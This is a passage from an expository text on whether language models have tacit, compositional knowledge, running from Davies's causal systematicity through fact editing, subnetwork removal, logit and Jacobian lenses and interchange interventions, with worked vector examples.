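Davies invented a case of this kind. A speaker stores the list theory in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, and two types of nutrient keep the cells working. We can suppose that each row has its own supply of one nutrient and each column has its own supply of the other. If the supply to the "Ann" row fails, the speaker loses all ten sentences about Ann, as the 21-axiom theory predicts, even though the speaker has only a list.

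Davies argued that the nutrients are insensitive to the information in the cells. They can keep a cell working or let it fail, but they cannot carry a correction from one cell to another. If the speaker learns from "Ann sleeps" that "Ann" refers to someone else, the other nine cells do not change. Looking at revision therefore reveals that the speaker relies on a list, which looking at loss did not.

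The blog post includes the question of why there could not be an equivalent of the nutrient story for revision. Such an equivalent is easy to construct. An engineer could attach a program to the table network so that whenever someone changes one row, the program makes the same change to every other row with that name. Moving the vector for "Ann sleeps" by (2, −1) would then move the vectors for all ten "Ann" sentences by the same amount. The table would pass the revision test, although it would still answer each sentence by retrieving a single row.

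The updating program is a shared cause of changes to the table, but it does nothing when the network processes a sentence. The same problem affects experiments that retrain a neural network and observe which answers change, because training is separate from the process that produces the answers. To find out how a network processes a sentence, an experimenter has to interfere with the network while it is processing one.

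In 1990, Davies gave a general condition for this kind of processing. It applies to several transitions from input to output that follow a common pattern, such as those from the ten "Ann" sentences to their meanings. The system is causally systematic relative to that pattern if some mechanism inside it acts as "a causal common factor to mediate those several transitions". A system can meet this condition for one pattern and fail it for another, for example if it has a shared mechanism for each name but none for the predicates.

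The philosopher Jane Heal (1994) called Davies's version the best account of tacit knowledge then available. It requires the causal structure inside the speaker to match the logical structure of the theory, which philosophers call the mirror constraint. Wright objected that such a match might show only that the speaker is sensitive to the forms of words, not their meanings. For example, the shared mechanism for "Ann" might respond to the sound of the name. The objection is serious if the aim is to justify a theory of meaning, but less so if the question is whether a network builds phrases from representations of words, whatever those representations mean.

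### Whether language models can meet Davies's conditions

Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge of a rule. The system's inputs and outputs must represent something, its processing must be causally systematic, and inputs of the same type must share a physical property that determines how the system processes them. Davies called the third condition syntactic structure, but it has nothing to do with grammar in the usual sense.

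Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations fail the third condition. The pattern of activity for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no property that all inputs about coffee share. Without one, nothing ensures that the same mechanism will process them all. *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought* (1998) objects that Davies's criterion puts such networks in the same class as lookup tables, and proposes looking instead for many dispositions with the same physical basis.

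Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense if we relax the third condition. It is enough for the embedding layer to place similar inputs close together, even if they don't share an identical property, so that the model can recognise them as similar and process them in similar ways. For the second condition, Budding relies on experiments that change what a model outputs about a particular fact.

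Budding also sees this as a reply to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who asked in 1970 how we can tell which of many sets of rules guides a speaker if they all fit the speaker's behaviour. In her illustration, one network predicts "Paris" for every prompt about the Eiffel Tower through a common mechanism, while another has memorised a separate route for each prompt. Altering the common mechanism should change all the answers about the tower, whereas altering one memorised route should change only one answer.

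Her relaxed condition is looser than it needs to be for single words. In a standard transformer, "coffee" has the same embedding in both phrases, so the two inputs share an identical property at the start. Closeness matters for synonyms and paraphrases, which use different tokens.

An identical or similar embedding does not guarantee shared processing, because later layers can process neighbouring vectors very differently. For example, a unit that responds only above a threshold might respond to one vector but not to another close to it. Budding acknowledges that it is difficult to confirm whether similar inputs follow identical pathways, and regards the evidence from interventions as indirect.

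### Every sentence about Ann shares an embedding

The embedding creates a problem for Evans's test that the original list theory does not. One network described earlier retrieves two word vectors and passes them to 100 dedicated units, one for each sentence. Deleting its vector for "Ann" disables all ten units for "Ann" sentences. The combining network also loses ten sentences when its "Ann" vector is deleted. Losing the sentences together therefore shows only that they share an input, as they do in any transformer that uses the same token in all of them.

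Revision gives the same result. Overwriting the vector for "Ann" with the vector for "Bill" turns all ten "Ann" sentences into "Bill" sentences in both networks. The list theory predicted ten separate revisions because it assumed that each sentence was an unstructured whole, but a network can have a list in its later layers and still receive its input as separate words.

Moving to a deeper layer does not always help. In a left-to-right model, if "Ann" is the first word of all ten sentences, its hidden state at any given layer is the same in all of them, so damage at that position will affect all ten.

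The experimenter has to target the operation that produces the whole after the parts have come together. In a transformer, this usually involves at least two stages. Attention carries information about "Ann" to the position of "sleeps", and later components use the combined information. The two networks differ only at the second stage:

| Part removed | Sentences lost with addition | Sentences lost with dedicated units |
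|---|---|---|
| Vector for "Ann" | 10 | 10 |
| Connection that brings names and predicates together | 100 | 100 |
| One working component that produces a sentence vector | 100 | 1 |

Even the last row needs a control, because destroying any component that every output has to pass through would also remove all 100 sentences. The experimenter should check that the network can still do other things with the same words, such as spell them.

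A more convincing test changes the operation instead of destroying it. Suppose an experimenter makes the combining network count the predicate vector twice. "Ann sleeps" becomes (1, 2) + 2 × (0, 4) = (1, 10), and "Bill sings" becomes (3, 1) + 2 × (5, 0) = (13, 1). This single change produces 100 new results, all of which the experimenter can calculate in advance, whereas changing one dedicated unit can alter only one sentence.

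Learning tests need a similar correction. If a network learns something new about "Ann sleeps" by adjusting the vector for "Ann", the other nine "Ann" sentences will change too, whatever the later layers do. An experimenter can prevent this by freezing the word vectors and training only the later weights. Training on one sentence will then usually affect many others if a shared operation with adjustable weights produces the sentence vectors, whereas only the active unit will change if the network has dedicated units. The effects on other sentences must also be correct, because shared weights can spread errors too.

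The number of sentences that fail is also harder to interpret in real networks. Several layers may do similar work, so removing one may have no visible effect even though it normally contributes. One unit may also take part in many unrelated decisions, so removing it may affect sentences that have no word in common. In such a network, which sentences fail together is more informative than how many fail.

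### What editing a fact reveals

Budding's main evidence comes from a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who located and changed facts in an early language model. They first disrupted the model's activations until it no longer completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" correctly. They then restored the original activations step by step to see which ones brought back the answer "Paris". Multi-layer perceptrons in the middle layers were important for recovering it.

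The second stage treated these perceptrons as a memory that pairs keys with values. The key is a vector that represents the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and the value is a vector that carries properties of the subject, such as its location. Meng and colleagues changed the weights so that the key for the Eiffel Tower produced a new value, one optimised to make the model answer "Rome". Their method is called rank-one model editing. In its simplest form, an edit of this type changes a weight matrix W to

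W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

where k is the key and v* is the new value. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*. Any other key q receives the same change scaled by (k · q) / (k · k). If k is (1, 2), the edit has no effect on the key (2, −1), which is at right angles to it, but the key (1, 1) receives 60% of the change.

Meng and colleagues measured whether the new fact carried over to paraphrases and whether unrelated facts stayed the same. Budding reports that both scores were high but imperfect. She concludes that the edited components act as causal common factors, which she considers compelling though preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge in at least some language models.

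Part of this result follows from the model processing text from left to right. "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower is the main tourist attraction in" are identical up to "Tower", so the hidden state at "Tower" is the same in both prompts, and an edit at that position must produce the same new vector in both. This is the shared-embedding problem again, several layers later. But although each edit targeted only one statement of the fact, the rest of the model turns the new vector into the new location under different wordings, which suggests some shared later processing.

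But the shared processing need not be compositional. A successful edit affects every wording of one fact and leaves other facts alone. In Evans's language, this would be like changing "Ann sleeps" and its paraphrase "Ann is asleep" without changing "Ann sings". A list with one entry for each fact would give the same result if the model could match paraphrases to the same entry. Budding's argument may well establish tacit knowledge of individual facts, which is what she set out to show, but the same evidence fits the list theory at least as well as the theory with separate axioms for names and predicates.

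Asking about an edit's consequences is a better test than paraphrasing it. If a model works out the tower's country from its city, an edit that moves the tower to Rome should also change the country to Italy. If the model stores the city and country separately, it may answer "Rome" to one question and "France" to the other. Budding gives an example in which a consequence did carry over. After an edit moved the tower to Berlin, the model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to it. This is encouraging, but the new vector might simply have made words associated with Berlin more likely, without any step that combined the locations of the tower and the gate. A question about the tower's distance from Munich would be harder to answer through loose association.

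Editing is also a poor substitute for removal. Budding describes a follow-up by Peter Hase and colleagues (2023), who found that edits elsewhere worked about as well as edits in the places the first stage had identified. An edit can therefore insert a new fact at a layer that did not store the old one, since later layers can use information in the hidden state regardless of which layer supplied it. A successful edit shows that the model can use information from that location, but not that it normally does.

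### Removing one subroutine at a time

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, applied a removal test to the later weights of trained networks. They gave each network a task that depends on two simpler judgements, which they call subroutines. They looked for a subnetwork, a part of the network that could make one judgement without the other, and removed it. If the network makes the two judgements separately, it should lose that judgement and keep the other. If it has learned only a template for the combination, it should lose both equally.

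In one task, the network received four images and had to choose the odd one out. In three of them, one shape was inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. Two other tasks each paired one of these properties with the number of shapes. The language tasks used four sentences instead of images. For example, three sentences had a singular subject with a singular verb, and the fourth had a mismatch, as in "the senator to the side of the parents are young". Other sentences were used to test agreement between words such as "himself" and "themselves" and the nouns they referred to.

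The image networks were ResNet50 and a wider version of it, which both process images through layers of local filters. The language model was BERT-Small, a four-layer transformer. Lepori and colleagues trained 30 networks of these types from scratch, and 29 reached at least 99.4% accuracy. They excluded a vision transformer because it never reached 90% on any task.

To find a subnetwork, they froze the trained weights w and searched for a mask m, a list of ones and zeros that keeps some weights and switches off the others. The search minimised

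L(w ⊙ m) + λ × (number of weights kept)

where L is the error on one judgement, ⊙ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask, and λ is a small penalty that favours small subnetworks. An optimiser cannot easily search over ones and zeros, so the mask started with intermediate values that training gradually pushed towards zero or one.

The test for each subnetwork used two sets of images. In the first set, the odd image showed touching shapes with neither inside the other, so it could be identified only by judging whether one shape was inside another. In the second set, the odd image showed one shape inside another without touching it, so it could be identified only by judging whether the shapes touched. A subnetwork for "inside" should do better on the first set than on the second, and the network left after removing it should do better on the second.

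The subnetworks specialised as predicted in all 16 combinations of architecture, task and judgement. After the subnetworks were removed, the remaining network showed a statistically significant difference between the two sets in 8 of the 16.

The removal result is more important because of a control experiment. Lepori and colleagues ran the same search on ResNet50 and BERT-Small networks with random weights, and still found subnetworks that could make one judgement and not the other. The degree of specialisation differed significantly between subnetworks from trained and random networks in only 3 of 10 comparisons. A mask can evidently create an ability by selecting useful weights from random ones. After removal, however, trained and random networks differed significantly in 7 of 10 comparisons. Random ResNets fell to chance on both sets of images, and random BERT networks often showed the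 opposite of the predicted pattern.

The control did not treat trained and random networks quite equally. For each trained network and judgement, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 settings for the search and, among those that produced an accurate subnetwork, kept the one with the largest predicted difference after removal on a validation set. They then reused these settings for the random networks. This may explain some of the contrast, but it would hardly explain why so many random BERT networks showed the reverse pattern.

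They also compared subnetworks within one ResNet50 by dividing the number of weights that all the compared subnetworks share by the number that any of them uses. Three searches for "inside" found nearly the same weights, with overlaps of 0.96 to 0.99 depending on the layer, while three searches for "number" overlapped by only 0.13 to 0.52. The overlap between the two judgements was 0.03 to 0.32, but this comparison used only the weights common to all three searches for each judgement, which tends to lower the figure. The results still indicate that "inside" relies on a fairly definite set of weights in that network.

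In the ResNet50 networks that judged number and contact, however, removing the "contact" subnetwork had the predicted effect, but removing the "number" subnetwork did not. Lepori and colleagues suggest that contact occupied a small separate subnetwork while number was more spread out. The sizes do not fit this description well, since in two of the three networks the "contact" subnetworks contained over 6 million weights and the "number" subnetworks fewer than 700,000.

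Removal affected the two judgements more selectively when BERT-Small started from weights pretrained on ordinary text. Pretraining on images brought no clear benefit in the vision tasks.

The experiment largely avoids the shared-embedding problem. The masks for BERT-Small covered at most 12,845,056 weights, which is the size of its four layers and a final matrix, excluding the word embeddings. Deleting a word vector therefore cannot explain the results. But a removed subnetwork might only carry information about the verb to the end of the network, without combining it with information about the subject. The network could also check the relevant noun without identifying it as the subject, because it was always the second word of the sentence, as Lepori and colleagues acknowledge.

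The results are good evidence that some networks keep two parts of a task separate, and that both parts contribute to the answer. They provide little evidence about how the networks combine the parts. Two yes-or-no judgements have only four possible combinations, so a table with four entries would handle them as well as a general rule. Each network also learned only one task, so the experiment could not show whether the same "inside" subnetwork would work with both contact and number.

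Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2021) had earlier looked for this kind of reuse and did not find it. A network that had learned both addition and multiplication used different subnetworks for each. On SCAN, a test built from commands such as "jump twice", subnetworks that handled one portion of the commands often failed on another. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the networks did not flexibly recombine their subroutines. Lepori and colleagues point out that Csordás and colleagues never searched for a subnetwork for a single operation such as "twice", so their results do not rule one out.

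## Whether networks compute the parts on the way to the whole

In Lepori and colleagues' tasks, neither judgement depended on the other. Other problems form a chain, where the result of one step is the input to the next. One example is finding the birth year of the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*. The obvious method is to find the author, John Boyne, and then Boyne's birth year, 1971. The task has the form

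y = g(f(x))

where x is the book, f takes a book to its author, and g takes a person to a birth year. The author, f(x), is the intermediate value. Step-by-step processing computes the author and uses it to reach the year. Direct processing goes from the book to the year without it, for instance by storing a year for each book.

Chaining functions resembles combining phrase meanings. "The author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*" is a constituent of the longer phrase that begins "the birth year of", so finding the author first means interpreting the smaller constituent before the larger one. But the network has to supply Boyne's name, which isn't in the question, whereas "Ann" and "sleeps" are both in the input. The answer also depends on facts about the world. A person can understand the question without knowing who wrote the book, so a wrong year is not evidence of a failure to combine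 meanings.

### Knowing both steps is not enough

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick) uses 18 tasks of this form. Nine chain two facts, such as film to director to birth year. Three ask for a word's antonym in another language, and four are arithmetic, such as adding 100 and then doubling. The other two involve reversing a shortened word and naming a rotated colour. Each prompt gave ten examples, showing only the input and the final answer, followed by a new input. The prompts did not state the two steps, because that might have encouraged the model to follow them.

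Khandelwal and Pavlick began by measuring the compositionality gap, a term that Ofir Press and colleagues introduced in 2022. The gap is the share of examples where a model gets the composition wrong, among those where it gets both steps right separately. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. On four representative tasks, it fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest. Models that reason in text before answering did better. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation.

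A model that stored each final answer separately would show such a gap, since knowing the two steps would not help it. But some of the errors may have come from misreading the task, because the model had to infer it from ten examples. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as models got larger.

Newer models still often fail to combine facts they know when they answer without reasoning in text. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families this way. From memory, they correctly answered only 37–64% of two-step questions, although they knew every fact involved, and at most 12% of questions with four or more steps. The same models did much better when the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, getting at least 94% right for up to three steps.

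Smaller models can recall facts and still fail to combine them. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the test question asks for the birth year of a person who was born in the same year as someone else. Most of the models did little better than random guessing, although they were nearly perfect at recalling a single birth year. Only the models from the largest training runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text, had an advantage over guessing, and 500 tokens of background text mostly removed it.

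### Reading the intermediate value

To find out how the model reached its correct answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate value with the logit lens, a method that a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. At the end of its processing, a language model multiplies the hidden state by an unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token, to get a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the hidden state h_ℓ of an earlier layer ℓ:

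scores at layer ℓ = W_U h_ℓ

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the scores indicate what the model would predict if its processing stopped at that layer. Suppose the row for "John" is (2, 0) and the row for "1971" is (0, 3). A hidden state of (2, 1) gives "John" a score of 4 and "1971" a score of 3. If later layers change the state to (2, 3), the scores become 4 and 9, so the year now scores higher than the author.

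Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the signal for each value by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top token and 1/10 for the tenth. They tracked only the first token of each value and took the highest reciprocal rank across the positions of the query. They used only examples where the model solved both steps and the composition. They dropped six tasks that had fewer than ten such examples in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which left twelve.

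The results differed sharply between tasks. When the model had to give the Spanish antonym of a word, such as "auténtico" for "bogus", the English antonym ("authentic") peaked clearly before the Spanish word became dominant. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the lens showed no sign of the director in almost all examples, although the model had answered all of them correctly. Even adding 10 and then doubling produced a different pattern from adding 100 and then doubling.

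For each example, Khandelwal and Pavlick also recorded the highest reciprocal rank that an intermediate value reached at any layer. The distribution had two peaks, with 82% of the examples either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. They read this as evidence of two mechanisms, one compositional and one direct. However, reciprocal rank exaggerates the division, because only ranks three to ten fall between the two groups, while the lower group covers every rank from 11 to the bottom of a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

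The visibility of intermediate values was only weakly related to accuracy across tasks (r² = 0.22). Within individual tasks, intermediate values often appeared even when the final answer was wrong.

### When one shift reaches the answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick suspected that a model skips the intermediate value when it has a simpler way to get the answer. For each task, they looked for a single vector that could be added to any input's embedding to give a result close to the answer's row in the unembedding matrix. Adding this vector is a translation, like the shift of (2, −1) that turned every "Ann" sentence into a "Bill" sentence. They estimated the vector from 100 examples and used cosine similarity to measure its accuracy on the rest.

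The signal for the intermediate value was weaker in tasks that a translation fitted better (r² = 0.65 across tasks). This was also true in four other models, with r² from 0.61 to 0.75.

A natural explanation is that each layer of a transformer adds to the hidden state, so the input embedding remains part of the sum. If the same shift takes nearly every film to roughly the right year, the layers can add that shift without computing the director. If no single shift works, the model has to do something else, such as compute an intermediate value. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that models treat relations they represent well as basic units and combine steps only for the others.

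The measure may account for some of the correlation. Birth years probably have similar output vectors, so a shift that sent every film to the middle of those vectors would get a high cosine similarity without identifying the right year. Consistent with this, a translation's fit to the second step alone, such as director to birth year, also predicted the mechanism fairly well (r² = 0.51), while the fit to the first step did not (r² = 0.02). The type of answer may therefore matter more than the relation between film and year.

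Even so, the finding is a reason for caution about taking regular geometry as evidence of step-by-step composition. In these tasks, evidence of an intermediate step was weakest where the relation between input and answer vectors was most regular. This does not contradict the studies that predict phrase vectors from word vectors, because those studies relate a whole to its parts, not an answer to its input.

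Direct processing does not require a lookup table. If the same shift works for every film, the network combines the film and the task in a general way. It could then be compositional with respect to those two parts but not with respect to the two relations that make up the task.

### Why a missing signal does not prove absence

The logit lens did not detect the director, but the hidden states could still have encoded the director in a form the lens cannot decode, because the method assumes that earlier layers use the same format as the last one. Suppose an earlier layer stored the author as (0, 2), and a later layer swapped the two numbers. The lens would give "John" a score of 0 and "1971" a score of 6, even though the network had computed only the author.

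The Jacobian lens corrects for such changes of format. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) estimated how a small change to a hidden state affects the model's final hidden states, on average over a thousand texts. They used this estimate to translate each layer before reading it. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate values, the method recovered more of those values than the logit lens. The improvement was modest for two-step facts but substantial for arithmetic and for prompts in several languages.

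Both lenses normally decode single tokens. Khandelwal and Pavlick tracked only the first token of each value, so a director such as Martin Scorsese would count as present only if the first token of his name ranked highly. Many antonyms are short, common words that fit in one token. Some of the difference between the two tasks may therefore come from comparing ordinary words with names.

A network can also use information that a better lens, such as the Jacobian lens, misses. Gurnee and colleagues had a Claude model continue a passage whose lines were all about the same width. The model broke lines in roughly the right places, which requires some record of how many characters a line has. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the lens's vectors for numbers in the forties with its vectors for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When they asked the model for the length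 of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

A more powerful decoder could produce an intermediate result that the model itself had not computed. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that hidden states preserve the whole input, so a decoder that contained information about who directed *Cape Fear* could work out the name from the title. Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a different prompt and reads what the model generates, carries some of this risk because it uses the model's own later processing. Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated their analysis with a version of Patchscopes and found broadly similar patterns, but a weaker relationship with geometry (r² = 0.30).

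A positive signal can also mislead. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) warns that English tokens in a lens reading do not establish that the model is computing in English. When Gurnee and colleagues asked a model in Chinese for the antonym of "small", the English word "big" appeared in the middle layers, even though the task involves no translation. So "authentic" may appear before "auténtico" because the model forms most answers in a shared format and chooses the language late. In that case, the model would still find the antonym before its Spanish form, but it need not have found an English word and then translated it.

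### Moving an intermediate value between questions

Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether the intermediate values they had decoded affect the answer. They paired tasks that share a first step, such as translating a word's antonym into Spanish and translating it into German. They took a hidden state from a German question where the intermediate value was clearly visible and inserted it into a Spanish question about a different word. If the state carries the antonym, the model should give the Spanish translation of the German question's antonym.

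In examples with a visible intermediate value, the score for the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95 on average, and the score for the predicted new answer rose by 0.20. This is evidence that the antonym was in the state and that the model used it. But the score for the German answer rose by 0.24, so the state also contained either that answer or information about the German task. Moving states between the two arithmetic tasks mainly raised the score for the answer to the other sum, which suggests that those states contained a finished result.

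The comparison with direct examples is more informative. Every inserted state came from a question with a visible intermediate value, but the effects were smaller when the network seemed to process the receiving question directly. This is better evidence for direct processing than a lens reading that shows no intermediate value, because the network was given a usable value and used it less. However, the states were inserted at a point where visible values typically appeared, so a network that used the value at a different point would also have shown a small effect.

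Gurnee and colleagues obtained stronger results with the Jacobian lens. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the spider component of the hidden states with an ant component and left the rest unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In the failed trials, the model may have processed the question directly, or the swap may have captured only part of the model's representation.

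The "ant" vector might already have contained some "6", in which case the swap would have inserted the answer directly. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate value took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This is good evidence that the model used the animal before it computed the number of legs.

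### The order of the steps

Research on two-step recall began with prompts like "The mother of the singer of this song is". In 2024, Sohee Yang and colleagues used interventions to look for each step inside language models. Eden Biran and colleagues found that models complete the two steps at different layers and positions. The researchers corrected some wrong answers by copying a hidden state from a later layer back to an earlier one. This suggests that the intermediate value formed too late for the remaining layers to use it.

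A correct answer does not guarantee that a model took both steps. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier experiment removed a model's knowledge of the first fact, yet the model could still answer some of the questions that depended on it. The model may have associated the start of the chain with the answer, or guessed from the wording of the question. Yang and colleagues later designed a test that leaves out opportunities for such shortcuts.

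The order in which values become readable is harder to interpret in longer chains. Liu and colleagues used Patchscopes on questions with two to four steps, keeping only those where the model answered the whole question and every step correctly. In Llama 3 8B, the first intermediate value in two-step questions became readable at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at layer 10.1. In four-step questions, the answer became readable at layer 4.2, before the first intermediate value at 5.6. Liu and colleagues conclude that models retrieve several links of the chain in parallel and select the answer in later layers.

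An answer that can be read from the early layers may be only a guess from the wording, and may not influence the output. Liu and colleagues disrupted the early-layer states at the end of the question, where the answer had appeared. In GPT-J, an older and weaker model, this had more effect than disrupting the subject of the question, such as the name of the song. In Llama 3, it had much less effect. The early answer therefore seems to have contributed little in Llama 3, the model with the clearest reversal.

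Arithmetic provides clearer evidence because each step needs the result of the one before. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the Jacobian lens's ranking in that order at successive depths, and interventions confirmed that they mattered at those depths. In other models, only part of the chain is readable. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines CODI, which reasons through a series of vectors instead of written words. On a seven-step task, only the sixth and seventh values became readable. The model may have reached the answer without computing the first five, or stored them in a form the logit lens doesn't detect.

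### Networks trained on invented facts

Commercial models are trained on so much text that nobody can be sure which combinations of facts are new to them. In 2024, Boshi Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by training transformers on invented facts, and they identified a circuit for two-step recall. Zhang, Wang and colleagues extended the approach with an eight-layer transformer in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026). Each invented entity had 20 relations to other entities. Zhang and colleagues divided the facts into two groups and trained the model on every individual fact, but the two-step questions in training only chained facts from the first group.

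| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chained in training | Chained in training | Perfect, after long training |
| Never chained | Chained in training | Clear gains, later still |
| Chained in training | Never chained | Near chance |
| Never chained | Never chained | Near chance |

A lookup table could not have answered the held-out questions in the first row. The logit lens showed the intermediate entity by layer 5, at the position of the first relation. Zhang and colleagues then replaced this state with the state for the same entity from an unrelated single fact. After the replacement, the model usually failed early in training but usually succeeded later, and this improvement coincided with the improvement on held-out questions. The network had apparently learned to represent an entity the same way regardless of which fact led to it. Replacing the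 state with noise reduced performance, so the model was using the state.

The failures came from the second step. When the network answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. The upper layers are therefore trained to look up a fact from an intermediate value only if that fact is part of a chain in the training data. In support of this, Zhang and colleagues found that a linear map from layer 5 to the last layer was almost exact for single facts but much less accurate for two-step questions. When the layers shared weights, so that the result of a first pass went through the same layers again, the network could handle all four types of question.

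The original network thus had an intermediate representation and used it, which meets two of the conditions for compositional processing, but it met the generality condition only for second facts that it had already chained with others. Finding an intermediate value in one set of questions therefore does not show that the network can use the same process for every fact it has learned.

A network can also succeed on a new combination because it is equivalent to one from training. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026), models that answered without written steps were nearly perfect on some new combinations of functions and got 0% on others. They did well when a new combination was equivalent to a familiar one, for example because two functions gave the same result in either order. Models that wrote out each step were nearly perfect on all the new combinations.

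### Merging words at different layers

The intermediate values in these experiments are facts, whereas Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) studied linguistic constituents in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* Their method, Constituent-Aware Pooling, replaces the hidden states of all the tokens in a word or phrase with a single vector at a chosen layer. For example, the pieces "m", "amm" and "al" become one state for "mammal". The vector can be the sum, average or entry-by-entry maximum of the tokens' states, or just the last token's state. They argue that merging a constituent's tokens should do little harm if the model already treats the constituent as a unit at that layer.

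They tested eight models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Gemma, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The tasks were to name a term from its definition, give a synonym, and give a more general term, such as "animal" for "cat". They used only questions that a model had answered correctly before the change. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when they averaged the states at different depths:

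| Model, constituent and task | 1% depth | 25% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, words, definitions | 25.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, words, synonyms | 99.9 | 83.5 | 50.6 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, words, general terms | 100.0 | 77.0 | 24.4 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, words, definitions | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, phrases, definitions | 94.4 | 89.9 | 74.7 | 62.2 |

Merging whole phrases did far more damage than merging the pieces of a word. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models combine tokens gradually over many layers, and that no single layer composes meaning.

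Merging may fail because it creates states the network has never processed. Aljaafari and colleagues tested this possibility with three controls on fine-tuned models. In Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, accuracy was 68.9% after merging words at a quarter of the model's depth. Restoring the vectors to their usual length made little difference (67.1%), so their length was not the problem. Merging random groups of tokens reduced accuracy to 39.0%, and repeating the merged vector to keep the original number of positions reduced it to 3.0%.

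The comparison with random groups shows that linguistic structure matters. Aljaafari and colleagues also take it as proof that unfamiliar states do not explain the damage, but both kinds of merging produce unfamiliar states, and random groups may produce stranger ones. If anything, the advantage of real words suggests that the model treats their pieces as belonging together to some extent. The repeated vectors show how badly an unusual input can disrupt a model. Merging also changes the number of positions between words, which Aljaafari and colleagues acknowledge may contribute to the damage.

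Training a model briefly on merged states would be a better control. If the model soon recovered, unfamiliarity would be the likely cause of the original drop. The study's fine-tuning reduced many of the drops, but it trained the models on the tasks, not on merged states.

A drop in performance would not be evidence against compositional processing even if unfamiliar states played no part in it. Smolensky's network multiplies the vector for each name by a vector for its role, then adds the results. If an experimenter averaged "Ann" (1, 2) and "Bill" (3, 1) before that multiplication, the result would be (2, 1.5) whoever was the subject, and the network could no longer distinguish "Ann saw Bill" from "Bill saw Ann". It would fail because it needs separate vectors for the two names to combine them.

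## Replacing the parts inside a network

Averaging hidden states, as Aljaafari and colleagues did, can create a vector that the network never produces in normal operation. An interchange intervention reduces this risk because it replaces one hidden state with another that the same network produced for a different input. Khandelwal and Pavlick did this when they moved states between Spanish and German questions. The method can also test a specific algorithm if the experimenter first works out what the algorithm would return after the same replacement.

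### One replacement, step by step

Take the combining network, with "Ann sleeps" as the base sentence and "Bill sings" as the source:

1. Run the network on "Bill sings" and record the vector it retrieves for the name, (3, 1).
2. Run the network on "Ann sleeps", for which it retrieves (1, 2) and (0, 4).
3. Before the network adds these two vectors, overwrite (1, 2) with (3, 1).
4. Let the network finish. It returns (3, 1) + (0, 4) = (3, 5).

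Suppose an algorithm identifies the name and the predicate and then combines them. If we change the name from Ann to Bill and leave the predicate alone, the algorithm should return the vector for "Bill sleeps", which is (3, 5). The network returned the same vector after the replacement. If later stages had ignored the new state, the network would have returned (1, 6), its vector for "Ann sleeps". If the new state had carried the whole source sentence, the network would have returned (8, 1), its vector for "Bill sings".

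The experimenter repeats the procedure for many pairs of sentences. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. This score depends on the choice of pairs. If both sentences are about Ann, the replacement changes nothing, so even a network that ignores the name would produce a match.

### Variables without units of their own

The combining network keeps the name in its own vector, but trained networks often mix several pieces of information in the same units. Suppose a network stores a name value n and a predicate value p as the pair (n + p, n − p). "Ann sleeps" has n = 2 and p = 1, so its state is (3, 1). "Bill sings" has n = 5 and p = 3, so its state is (8, 2). Replacing only the first number in Ann's state with the first number in Bill's would give (8, 1), which decodes to n = 4.5 and p = 3.5. Neither value appears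 in either sentence. An experimenter who knew the code could recover n and p from Ann's state, change n to 5, keep p at 1 and convert back to get (6, 4), the state for "Bill sleeps".

Distributed alignment search, a method from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, looks for such a code automatically. It learns a matrix W that rotates the hidden state, and it treats the first k entries of the rotated state as the variable. The new state is

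h′ = W⁻¹[first k entries of W·h(source), remaining entries of W·h(base)]

Training adjusts W while the network stays fixed, so that the outputs after replacement match the algorithm's as often as possible. The experimenter then measures how often they match on new pairs. The first k entries define a subspace, a set of directions in the hidden state that carries one variable.

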